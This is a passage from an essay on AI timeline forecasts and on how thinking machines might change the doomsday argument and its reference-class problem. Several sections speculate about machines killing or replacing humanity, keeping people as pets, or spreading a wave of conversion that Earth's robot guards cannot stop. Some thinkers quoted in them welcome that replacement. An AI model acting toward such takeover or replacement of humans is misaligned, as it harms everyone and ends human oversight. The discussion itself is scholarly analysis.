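AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an invented example to show a subtler problem with the claim that recent predictions resemble failed ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two thirds of the twenty-year ones and one third of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions therefore have shorter horizons on average than the whole collection, even though people's habits never changed. If the two groups look alike, as they did to Armstrong and Sotala, then the recent predictions must differ from the old ones.

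AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times, but all six predictions from before 1980 in its edited set had waiting times shorter than the thirty-year median. If each had an even chance of being shorter, that would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. Those six people were probably more optimistic than later forecasters, though the much larger group in Michie's poll was not.

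People in 1985 and 2005 could both reasonably have expected to wait about twenty years, even though it may look as if they learned nothing in between. Someone who thinks there is a 3.4 per cent chance of a breakthrough in any given year, whatever has happened so far, should always put the median date twenty years ahead. AI Impacts makes the general point that some sensible priors look the same after time has passed.

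### Surveys of researchers

People choose whether to make public predictions, and a startling date is more worth publishing than a dull one. AI Impacts compared seven survey results with public statements by similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later. Who attends a surveyed conference matters as much as whether people volunteer their predictions. The median date was 2056 at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, and 2040 at a 2009 conference on AGI.

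Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 and first published in 2016; 2025 is the date of the online copy. They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which surveys people who have recently published at leading conferences on machine learning. Its definition is more demanding. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. A second question asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2016 the median date for the first question was 2061. The later results are:

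| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task barely changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. But AI Impacts also went from sampling two publication venues to sampling six, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, so the two samples aren't quite comparable. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't help fill the gap before 2022 because it changed the definition of human-level machine intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

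The dates are also less exact than they look. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities rather than a single year, and analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement calls, so differences of a year or so between published figures for the same survey are not meaningful.

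AI Impacts published the answers from December 2024 only in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received replies to about 10 per cent of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These researchers tend to see the newest systems first, so their underrepresentation may make the median later.

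The same survey asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent the year before, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Because the question covers a loss of power as well as extinction, these figures can't simply replace Leslie's prior of 5 per cent.

### The latest dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five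 times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year this happens was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it would happen after 2065.

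People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so these answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall probability reaches one half only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians taken over many people don't multiply exactly. The panel was also forecasting when it would agree that AGI existed, which might be some time after the machine was built.

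The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects far faster progress. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its nearest milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

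The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought the dates slightly closer again and gave a simple version of the calculation. It starts from "uplift", how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

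Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

Moravec and Bostrom used this same formula, with computer speed in place of programmers' speed, so here too a large disagreement about the starting point changes the date only a little. Staff at Anthropic, an AI company, estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average, while a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found an uplift as low as 1.04. The formula gives autumn 2027 for the first figure and spring 2030 for the second.

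But nobody has seen an automated coder, so the figure of 20 is a guess, as is the assumption that the doubling will continue. Kokotajlo was impressed that three methods, based on uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks models can complete, gave nearly the same date. He chose the inputs for all three, though, and the group admits in the update that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

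A program that replaces software engineers would still fall short of human-level intelligence in general. The group has a later milestone for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more than "a typical human" can do. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. The group's model gave him 70 and nearly 90 per cent for those dates, which he thought too confident.

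Kurzweil hasn't changed his date. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling it one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he kept that year in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. His consistency makes the forecast easy to score, but it also means he hasn't revised the date in response to anything that has happened since 1999, including the failure of his hardware forecast for 2019.

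The newest survey produced the earliest dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online at the start of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated human, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. The median answer is therefore between 2029 and 2031.

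The sample is small, and some of the respondents' answers are hard to reconcile. About 52 per cent said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66 per cent thought it was already here or would be within five years, so at least 18 per cent must have said both. Perhaps they expect the breakthrough soon, but Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that nobody is good at predicting breakthroughs.

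### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the disagreement comes only from different definitions. A forecast of an automated coder in 2028 and a forecast of a machine in 2050 that beats most professionals in every office job can both be right. Cybernews used a well-educated human as the standard, the Forecasting Research Institute used a 90th-percentile professional, and AI Impacts asked about every task that any worker does.

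However, definitions can't explain the gap within AI Impacts' survey, where respondents gave 2042 for the automation of every task and 2098 for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, puts the gap in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years. The survey's researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a particular surgeon or judge and everything that might prevent a machine from replacing them, while "task" does not. Anyone who quotes the 2042 date ought to mention 2098 as well, since both come from the same survey.

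Differences in what the forecasts assume explain more of the spread in dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's date assumes that AGI arrives this century. In August the AI Futures Project made clear that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of its forecasters had already been making that assumption, although the group's documents implied the opposite. Someone who expected regulation or a war over chip factories could accept the group's model completely and still give a date years later than the group's.

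Forecasters who use the same definitions and conditions still disagree, mostly about whether AI will speed up AI research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 24 years of work are left at today's pace. If the pace never changes, the work is done in 2050. If the pace doubles every two years because AI systems do more and more of the research, the work takes about six and a half years and is done in 2033. If half the work can't be hurried, because chip factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, it takes at least twelve years and is done in 2038 or later. Two people could therefore agree on how much work is left and still differ by 17 years on the date.

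Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about whether it would lead to explosive growth, and those in universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies. The company researchers can see how much their own tools help them, but their careers, and often shares they own, depend on rapid progress, so it isn't obvious whose judgement to prefer.

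Even people who expect acceleration disagree about how much to expect. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model used to leave out the time it takes to train a new AI system after someone finds a better method, and including that time lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress. Lifland then adjusted his own forecast toward faster progress, because the forecasting model leaves out AI systems that improve chip design and production.

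In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, and in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to *Bloomberg* reporting carried by Insider.gr. Such tests cover only the tasks chosen for them, and a month after Astra's release, most of the researchers in the Cybernews survey still did not think that AGI existed.

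### What the failures prove

Forecasters have been wrong about thinking machines for seventy years, but this is weak evidence that they are wrong now. As long as no such machine exists, every forecast whose date has passed was too early. Even if half of all forecasters were too pessimistic, we couldn't see their mistakes until the machine arrived. This is partly why Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failures all err in the same direction.

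Forecasts of smaller steps are a fairer test because they can prove either too optimistic or too cautious. The early ones were mostly too optimistic, as with Simon and chess, but several recent ones were too cautious. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) held in 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. In spring 2026, the institute's experts expected the longest software task that a model could do with 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

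Forecasters still err on the optimistic side. The AI Futures Project reckons that the world has moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. It also says it was wrong to predict that the Chinese government would pool the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The group's earlier model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland overruled it and said 2030, and he now thinks his own date looks more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded from their case studies that models generally do better than expert judgement. One unresolved forecast can't overturn that, but it does suggest that a model's precise figures can invite too much trust.

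The record does support much more uncertainty about any particular year, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, but *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, by the same authors, says that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a study of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

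Greater uncertainty can make an early date more likely without changing the median forecast. Suppose someone's forecast for human-level machine intelligence is a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of five years. She gives it about one chance in 30,000 of arriving before 2030. If she decides that forecasters have been too confident and widens the standard deviation to twenty years, that chance rises to 16 per cent, though her median is still 2050. A sceptic who distrusts every forecast of thinking machines should, for the same reason, distrust the forecast that they are a long way off.

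## How would thinking machines change the number of future humans?

Forecasts of thinking machines matter to the doomsday argument mainly because the machines could change how many humans are born. Once they exist, human births might stop within a few years or continue for a very long time, or humans might become a tiny part of a much larger population of minds. Judging how much difference the machines would make requires knowing roughly how many people would be born without them.

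### Births without thinking machines

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates that mothers under 18 accounted for 4.7 million births in 2024, or about 3.5 per cent of the total. That implies about 134 million births a year, close to the rate in the Population Reference Bureau's figures. At that rate, it would take almost 900 years to double the 117 billion births so far.

The birth rate will probably fall. The United Nations expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, compared with 3.3 in 1990, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself.

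The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. In their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they fit a model to 236 countries and find a country-specific downward trend in 219, with none levelling off. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date.

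The total number of births depends much less on when the population peaks than on whether fertility ever recovers. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) followed the UN's projections to 2100 and then moved every country gradually towards the same long-run fertility rate. For rates between 1.0 and 1.8 children per woman, they found that there would be no more than about 26 billion future births, so about four fifths of all human births would already have happened. At 1.2 children per woman, the present rate in East Asia, the population would fall to 1 billion by 2340 and 500 million by 2380.

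Spears and colleagues don't offer these figures as predictions, and their method isn't designed for very small populations. The result would also change completely if fertility recovered. The population would settle at about 8 billion if fertility began to return to replacement in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if the return began fifty years later. If people eventually live to 100 on average, as Spears and colleagues assume, a steady population of 8 billion would have 80 million births a year, or 8 trillion over 100,000 years.

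Low fertility could keep the total number of humans as low as a catastrophe would, even without thinking machines. Under the doomsday argument, our birth rank is about 57 times more probable if fertility never recovers than if the population stays at 8 billion for 100,000 years. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore take it partly as evidence that fertility will stay low.

### Extinction and captivity

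*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes two ways for a species to become extinct. It can die out and leave nothing behind, or it can change so much that it no longer counts as the same species. Human births end in both cases.

Machines might kill everyone. Bostrom writes that the actions of superintelligent machines could determine the future of humanity "and whether there will be one". He gives no separate probability for this. He repeats an earlier suggestion that it would be misguided to put the risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but that figure covers all causes and includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. He warns that estimates like his may be biased, because scholars who think the danger is serious are more likely to write about it.

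Machines could also take over without ending human births. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, a report on a 1999 conference about books by Kurzweil, Moravec and others, mentions that computers might keep people as a kind of pet. Captive humans might go on having children for a million years. The doomsday argument counts as strongly against that future as against a million years of freedom, since the number of births could be the same.

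### Descendants of another kind

Moravec and Minsky both expected machines to take our place and welcomed it. Minsky didn't think it made much sense to divide the future into "us" and "them". He expected people to replace worn-out organs, then add devices to their brains, and finally replace every part of the brain, turning themselves into machines. Robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He thought we owed our minds to all the creatures that had lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job was to make sure their struggle wasn't wasted.

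In the future Minsky described, people would choose how long to live, so there could be very few births even if nobody died. When he raised the idea with several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to think that lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. He asked how many "mind-children" we should make and who should decide what they were like, but didn't suggest an answer.

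According to the Los Angeles Times, Moravec suggested that the whole purpose of human beings was to build their successor species. But *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) describes a long and comfortable retirement for humans first. Robots do the work, governments tax the companies that own them, and everyone receives a pension, starting at an age that gradually falls towards birth. Only humans can vote. Machines eventually run the companies, and their programs contain laws that make them want to obey.

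In this scheme, anyone who wants to become much more than human must give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to set up a home in space. Moravec calls these emigrants, and companies whose parent firms on Earth have failed, "Exes". He expected the Exes to compete for space and materials, turning more and more matter into computers, until a wave of conversion spread outwards at almost the speed of light. Earth's robot guards would be unable to stop it, though simulated humans might go on living inside the computers.

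Moravec places all this in "2100 and beyond" but doesn't say when the wave would reach Earth. At present rates, about 10 billion more people will be born by 2100. If humanity's retirement lasted another 100,000 years with a steady population of 8 billion, trillions more would be born. His forecast of succession therefore doesn't determine whether our birth rank is early or ordinary, because that depends on how long the retirement lasts.

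The number of future humans also depends on how many children the pensioners want. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life has made a third child expensive and childlessness easier. Robots that paid the bills and helped look after children might make large families affordable again. But Spears and colleagues attribute low fertility partly to better alternatives to having children, and Moravec expected robot companies to compete to invent new alternatives, such as robotic playmates and luxury trips around the solar system. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

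Longer lives would reduce the number of births needed to keep a population steady. Bostrom notes that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. A population of 8 billion would then need 8 million births a year. Over 100,000 years that comes to 800 billion births, a tenth as many as if people lived to 100.

### Uploading

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) describes how someone might become a machine without a break in consciousness. A robot surgeon places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of an awake patient's brain, records the activity of the top few millimetres of tissue and writes a program that imitates it. While the patient presses a button, the program takes over from the tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.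 Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies and the program is connected to a new body.

If everybody chose the operation and nobody had children, human births would stop, although by Moravec's account every patient would have survived.

Uploading could also make the number of minds grow fast. Bostrom points out that copying an upload would take as long as copying a large program, perhaps minutes or hours. If an upload and all its copies were each copied once an hour, there would be 8.6 billion of them after 33 hours. The supply of computers to run them would limit the population. They might also be hard to count. Moravec expected uploaded people to exchange and merge memories until individuals were only temporary combinations of fragments.

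If copies belong in the reference class, the total number of observers could become enormous within days.

### Leslie's objection to replacement

Leslie objected to replacing people with computers mainly because he doubted that a computer would ever be conscious. Without consciousness, it could not have the happiness the enthusiasts hoped for, and a long life would be worth nothing to it.

Leslie also objected to philosophers who see no tragedy in extinction. They treat ethics as a way to reduce conflict between people who exist, and say that people who will never exist can't have a right to be born. On that view, a generation that handed the world to machines and chose to have no children would wrong no one. Leslie called this bad philosophy, though his article gives no argument against it. One can share his doubt about computers without accepting his view of future people. But if it doesn't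 matter whether anyone lives after us, that doubt gives much less reason to oppose such a handover.

Minsky had "no patience" with claims that machines must lack some vital ingredient. He wrote that every supposed proof of this assumes its conclusion, that there is a magical spark with no detectable properties. He also thought that if we saw a machine deal with setbacks as flexibly as a person does, we would certainly think it was conscious.

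This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have proved that machines can't be conscious, but Leslie claimed only that we don't know whether they can be. His doubt is enough to make replacement reckless. If there were even a one in ten chance that the machines were unconscious, replacing everyone with them would carry the same chance of ending all human happiness and putting none in its place.

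Moravec's thought experiment, in which a surgeon replaces brain tissue with a program, doesn't remove the doubt either. The program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, so the patient would report no difference whether or not the program contributed any consciousness of its own. The test can show that the imitation is accurate, but Leslie's worry is that an accurate imitation may not be enough for consciousness.

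### Settling space

The future population would be largest if somebody settled other planets and eventually other stars. Leslie thought humans might colonise the galaxy in a few million years, but machines are better suited to the work. Moravec describes space as gentle on machinery and deadly to the "wet chemistry" of living things. A small robot colony could land on an asteroid and use local materials and energy to build a much larger colony. Moravec had already dismissed the idea of breeding people for space. He argued that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because protein works only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures and is easily damaged by radiation.

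If he was right, a settled galaxy might contain hardly any biological humans. The number of humans ever born could stay below 200 billion while the number of minds grew with no obvious limit.

Moravec tried to estimate the limit. He thought that 10^15 bits would be enough to encode a human brain, and about 10^18 to encode a person together with a body and surroundings. The Bekenstein bound, a theoretical ceiling on how much information a given mass can hold within a given space, allows 10^45 bits for something the size and weight of a human body. So the matter in one body could in principle hold

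10^45 ÷ 10^18 = 10^27 people

That is almost 10 million billion times the number of humans born so far. But an upper limit on storage doesn't show that anyone could build such a computer, and Moravec admits that we can't guess how the Exes would do it. His estimate is best taken as a reason not to assume that room on planets would limit a machine population.

He also thought such minds would replay human history many times, in so much detail that the people in the replays would have feelings. He concluded that any given moment of experience was far more likely to belong to a replay than to the original. If so, a huge future would contain a great many people who believed they were roughly the 117 billionth human, and our apparent birth rank would be much weaker evidence against such a future.

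### How much the arrival date matters

Suppose human births stop when thinking machines arrive, whether because of a massacre or because everyone uploads. The likelihood ratio between two futures is then the larger total number of human births divided by the smaller one.

The first four rows of the table start from a total of 117 billion births up to 2022 and add 130 million a year, slightly less than the present rate. The other rows describe futures in which births continue. The galaxy row takes the 8 billion people alive in 2022 and applies Leslie's suggestion that fewer than one in ten million of all humans would have lived when we did.

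| What happens to human births | Total humans | How many times more probable our rank is if births stop in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| They stop in 2030 | 118 billion | 1 |
| They stop in 2050 | 121 billion | 1.02 |
| They stop in 2100 | 127 billion | 1.08 |
| They stop in 2500 | 179 billion | 1.5 |
| Fertility never recovers | 143 billion | 1.2 |
| 8 billion people with 1,000-year lives, for 100,000 years | 917 billion | 8 |
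| 8 billion people with 100-year lives, for 100,000 years | 8.1 trillion | 69 |
| Humans settle the galaxy | At least 80 million billion | At least 680,000 |

The date makes very little difference. Under the doomsday argument, someone who thought that births were equally likely to stop in 2030 or 2100 should raise the probability of 2030 from 50 per cent to 52 per cent. If the alternatives were 2030 and 2500, the probability of 2030 would rise only to 60 per cent. Each year of delay adds about a tenth of one per cent to the number of humans ever born, so two forecasters whose dates for thinking machines are 25 years apart would differ by less than 3 per cent on the total.

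The figure for 2500 also assumes that people keep having 130 million babies a year for almost five centuries. If fertility never recovers, nearly all of the remaining births will happen by 2500, so machines that ended human births in that year would hardly change the total.

Uncertainty about the number of past births doesn't make the date when births stop important to the total. The Population Reference Bureau thinks that, if anything, its method underestimates past births, because it assumes steady growth in prehistory. If the true number so far were twice the estimate, the total would be only 4 per cent larger if births stopped in 2100 instead of 2030.

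The date matters more if one counts years of life instead of births. Most people in the past died young, and the Population Reference Bureau assumes a life expectancy of about ten years for most of human history. Its population figures imply that all humans so far have lived about 2 trillion years in total. The UN's projections imply nearly 700 billion more between 2030 and 2100, so the later date would increase the total by about a third. This is still small compared with the factor of 69 for a stable population that lasts 100,000 years.

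What happens after the machines arrive therefore matters far more than the decade they arrive in. If they arrive in 2030, our birth rank is 69 times more probable if they kill everyone that year than if 8 billion people live alongside them for the next 100,000 years. But it is only 1.08 times more probable if they kill everyone in 2030 than if they do so in 2100. Most forecasting effort has gone into the date, and our birth rank is almost no evidence about it.

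### What the date does change

The date when thinking machines arrive can still affect the prior, because it helps determine which dangers humanity faces first. If they arrive in 2100 instead of 2030, people have to survive another seventy years of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases without the machines' help. Leslie's prior of 5 per cent for extinction within five centuries implies a risk of about 0.7 per cent over seventy years if the risk is spread evenly. If all of the risk falls in the first 150 years, as he came close to suggesting, the figure is about 2.4 per cent. His prior includes the danger from computers, so the risk from other dangers is somewhat lower.

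People could use those seventy years to learn how to make the machines safe. The delay would improve humanity's chance of survival if it reduced the risk from the machines by more than it increased other risks. By Leslie's figures, a reduction of two or three percentage points would be enough. However, Bostrom mentions that a civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence would have the superintelligence's foresight to help with every later danger. Delay would leave humanity exposed to those dangers without that help for longer.

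Small changes in the prior affect the posterior more than the extra births do. Leslie's estimates imply a likelihood ratio of 12.7, so raising the prior risk of extinction from 5 to 7 per cent raises the posterior from 40 to 49 per cent. Seventy years' worth of births would change that posterior by less than two percentage points.

The date also affects whether people settle space before the machines arrive. Bostrom suggests that self-sustaining colonies might exist within a few centuries, and that the risk of extinction would fall once people were spread over several planets and solar systems. A colony of a million people who lived to 80 would have only 12,500 births a year, so it would add little to the total at first, but it might survive a war or plague on Earth and later grow. Such colonies might already exist if the machines arrived in 2500, but not if they arrived in 2030.

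Colonies would offer less protection against the machines themselves, because machines could travel to other planets more easily than people can. In Moravec's account, the wave of conversion overtakes even the starships that left before it. If settling the galaxy takes millions of years, humans would not have time to do it first even if thinking machines were delayed by a few centuries. In nearly all forecasts, thinking machines arrive while humans still live on one planet, or a few at most, so any enormous population would come afterwards and would probably consist mostly of machines.

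## Do thinking machines count as observers like us?

A galaxy full of machines would make us extraordinarily early observers only if the machines belong to our reference class. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of that class, but the assumption doesn't specify who belongs to it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it would exist even if nobody expected thinking machines, since it's also unclear whether to count Neanderthals or all the great apes. Counting those who lived in the past adds the same number to the total in every possible future. But machine successors exist only in some futures, and they might outnumber all the humans who ever lived by a thousand to one, so counting them can change which future the doomsday argument favours.

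### Three futures

Suppose there are only three possibilities, with priors chosen for illustration. Humanity may die out without successors after 200 billion births (5 per cent), machines may replace it after the same number of births (15 per cent), or humans may continue until 200 trillion have been born (80 per cent).

As with two hypotheses, you divide each prior by the total number of observers and rescale the results. It is easiest to count in units of 200 billion, which makes 200 trillion equal to 1,000 units. If machines don't count, the three results are:

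5 ÷ 1 = 5

15 ÷ 1 = 15

80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08

These add up to 20.08, so the probability of extinction without successors is 5 ÷ 20.08, or about 25 per cent.

Now suppose machines count and 200 trillion of them will exist if they replace us. The total for succession becomes 1,001 units, and its result falls from 15 to 15 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.015. The three results add up to about 5.095, so the probability of extinction is 5 ÷ 5.095, or about 98 per cent.

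| Future | Prior | If machines don't count | If machines count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 5% | 24.9% | 98.1% |
| Succession by machines | 15% | 74.7% | 0.3% |
| Long human future | 80% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The probability that human births end early is above 98 per cent in both cases, but whether anybody comes afterwards depends on the reference class.

The 25 per cent for extinction is also less informative than it looks. Succession is still three times as likely as extinction, as it was in the priors, and both became more probable only because a long human future became less probable. The 75 per cent for succession is not necessarily good news, since machines might replace us by force.

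If machines count as observers, extinction becomes more likely than succession once the machine population would exceed 400 billion, because the total number of observers under succession is then more than three times the total under extinction. A few machines would hardly change the result, even if their minds were enormous.

### Leslie's coloured balls

In a passage of his book that Bostrom quotes, Leslie suggests that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the choice of class, because we can draw a warning about the next few centuries from the argument even if we consider only humans. Those centuries would be heavily populated unless disaster struck. He thought it unlikely that people would, in that time, transfer human thought to machines in a way that led anyone to call the machines human.

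Bostrom replied that many people who had thought seriously about such machines, including Drexler, Moravec, Minsky, Kurzweil and himself, expected them by the middle of this century. Neither Drexler nor Minsky seems to have named a year, but the latest surveys support Bostrom. Most of the surveys' median dates fall between about 2030 and 2060, well within Leslie's few centuries. Leslie could still say that nobody will call these machines human, but then the probability of extinction would depend on how people use the word "human".

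Leslie also proposed that you could choose a reference class according to what you wanted to know. If you draw a red ball from an urn of numbered balls in several colours, you can treat it as a red ball and estimate how many reds there are, or treat it as a red-or-green ball and estimate how many there are of both. Similarly, someone interested in two-armed humans could count only those, while someone else could include descendants with three arms or "godlike intelligence".

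This works for an urn because you know which balls you might have drawn. If some of them were green, drawing a red one is some evidence that there aren't many green ones, and you should take that into account whichever colour you are asking about. In the three futures, the probability of extinction is 98 per cent if machines are treated as green balls you might have drawn, and 25 per cent if they are treated as balls outside the urn. Both figures are for the same event, so they can't both be right, and being free to choose the question doesn't resolve the conflict.

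Bostrom shows that the same conflict arises without machines. If your reference class is everyone born on or after the day you were born, you are among its first members, so you might conclude that humanity will end almost immediately. Leslie's answer, which he credited to Carter, was to adjust the priors. The prior probability that the species would end in the week of your birth is so tiny that even a large likelihood ratio leaves the posterior probability small.

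But adjusting the priors doesn't help if two classes are certain to end together. Bostrom's example is the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are convinced that this class will last exactly as long as humanity. Both ending before 2100 is then a single event with a single prior, say 25 per cent. Suppose also, with invented figures, that there will be 125 billion humans if the end is early and ten times as many if it is late, while the people who know about Crick and Watson will number 5 billion if it is early and a hundred times as many if it is late. Using the class of all humans raises the probability of an early end to 77 per cent, while using the class of people who know about Crick and Watson raises it to 97 per cent.

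Two reference classes can both give valid estimates only if the estimates are about different events. Someone with haemophilia might estimate how many haemophiliacs there will ever be and, separately, how many humans there will ever be. These estimates need not conflict, since gene therapy might eliminate haemophilia long before humanity dies out. But Bostrom doubts that a haemophiliac has any special reason to expect the therapy to succeed just because success would make her position among haemophiliacs more typical.

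That doubt also applies to succession, in which machines replace humans. Humans would then be in much the same position as haemophiliacs in a population that is about to be cured. If a haemophiliac's rank among haemophiliacs is no evidence that haemophilia will disappear, it is hard to see why our rank among humans should be evidence that machines will replace us. Yet leaving machines out of the reference class raised the probability of succession from 15 to 75 per cent.

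### Computers in the brain

Making species the criterion would avoid some of this by excluding machines from the class, however clever they were. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, asks where we would draw the line. He wonders whether earlier species of the genus *Homo* count, and whether gorillas and chimpanzees would count if they turned out to be cleverer than we thought. If so, our chances of colonising the galaxy would depend on the latest research into whether apes can learn language. Neal thinks such changes in the class could easily alter the probabilities by a factor of ten.

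Future people are a harder case. Neal imagines our descendants colonising the galaxy only after they start putting computers in their brains. If the implants exclude them from the reference class, the doomsday argument may no longer count against their colonising it. Suppose that everyone after the first 200 billion people in the long human future has such an implant and doesn't count, and that machines don't count either. All three futures then have the same number of observers who count, so the probabilities stay at 5, 15 and 80 per cent. Extinction without successors therefore has a probability of 5, 25 or 98 per cent, depending on who counts.

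Neal regards this as absurd. He writes that the choice of class "reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything", and that such a judgement shouldn't affect what we believe about the facts. In his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, where reasonable people can also differ. Neal answers that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class does not. Neal's objection is powerful if the criterion is species, because whether we should call someone with an implant human has no bearing on whether she can reach another star.

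Neal also questions why the members of the class should be individuals. Perhaps people consider the doomsday argument as members of an intellectual community. There were many such communities in the past, but modern communications have joined them into one. If civilisation collapsed without killing everyone, there would be many again, while a civilisation that settled the galaxy would probably remain a single community. Counting communities therefore makes colonisation more likely rather than less. A defender could reply that only individuals wonder when they were born. That reply would be harder to apply to machines that shared all their memories, as Moravec expected uploaded minds to do.

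### Counting only conscious machines

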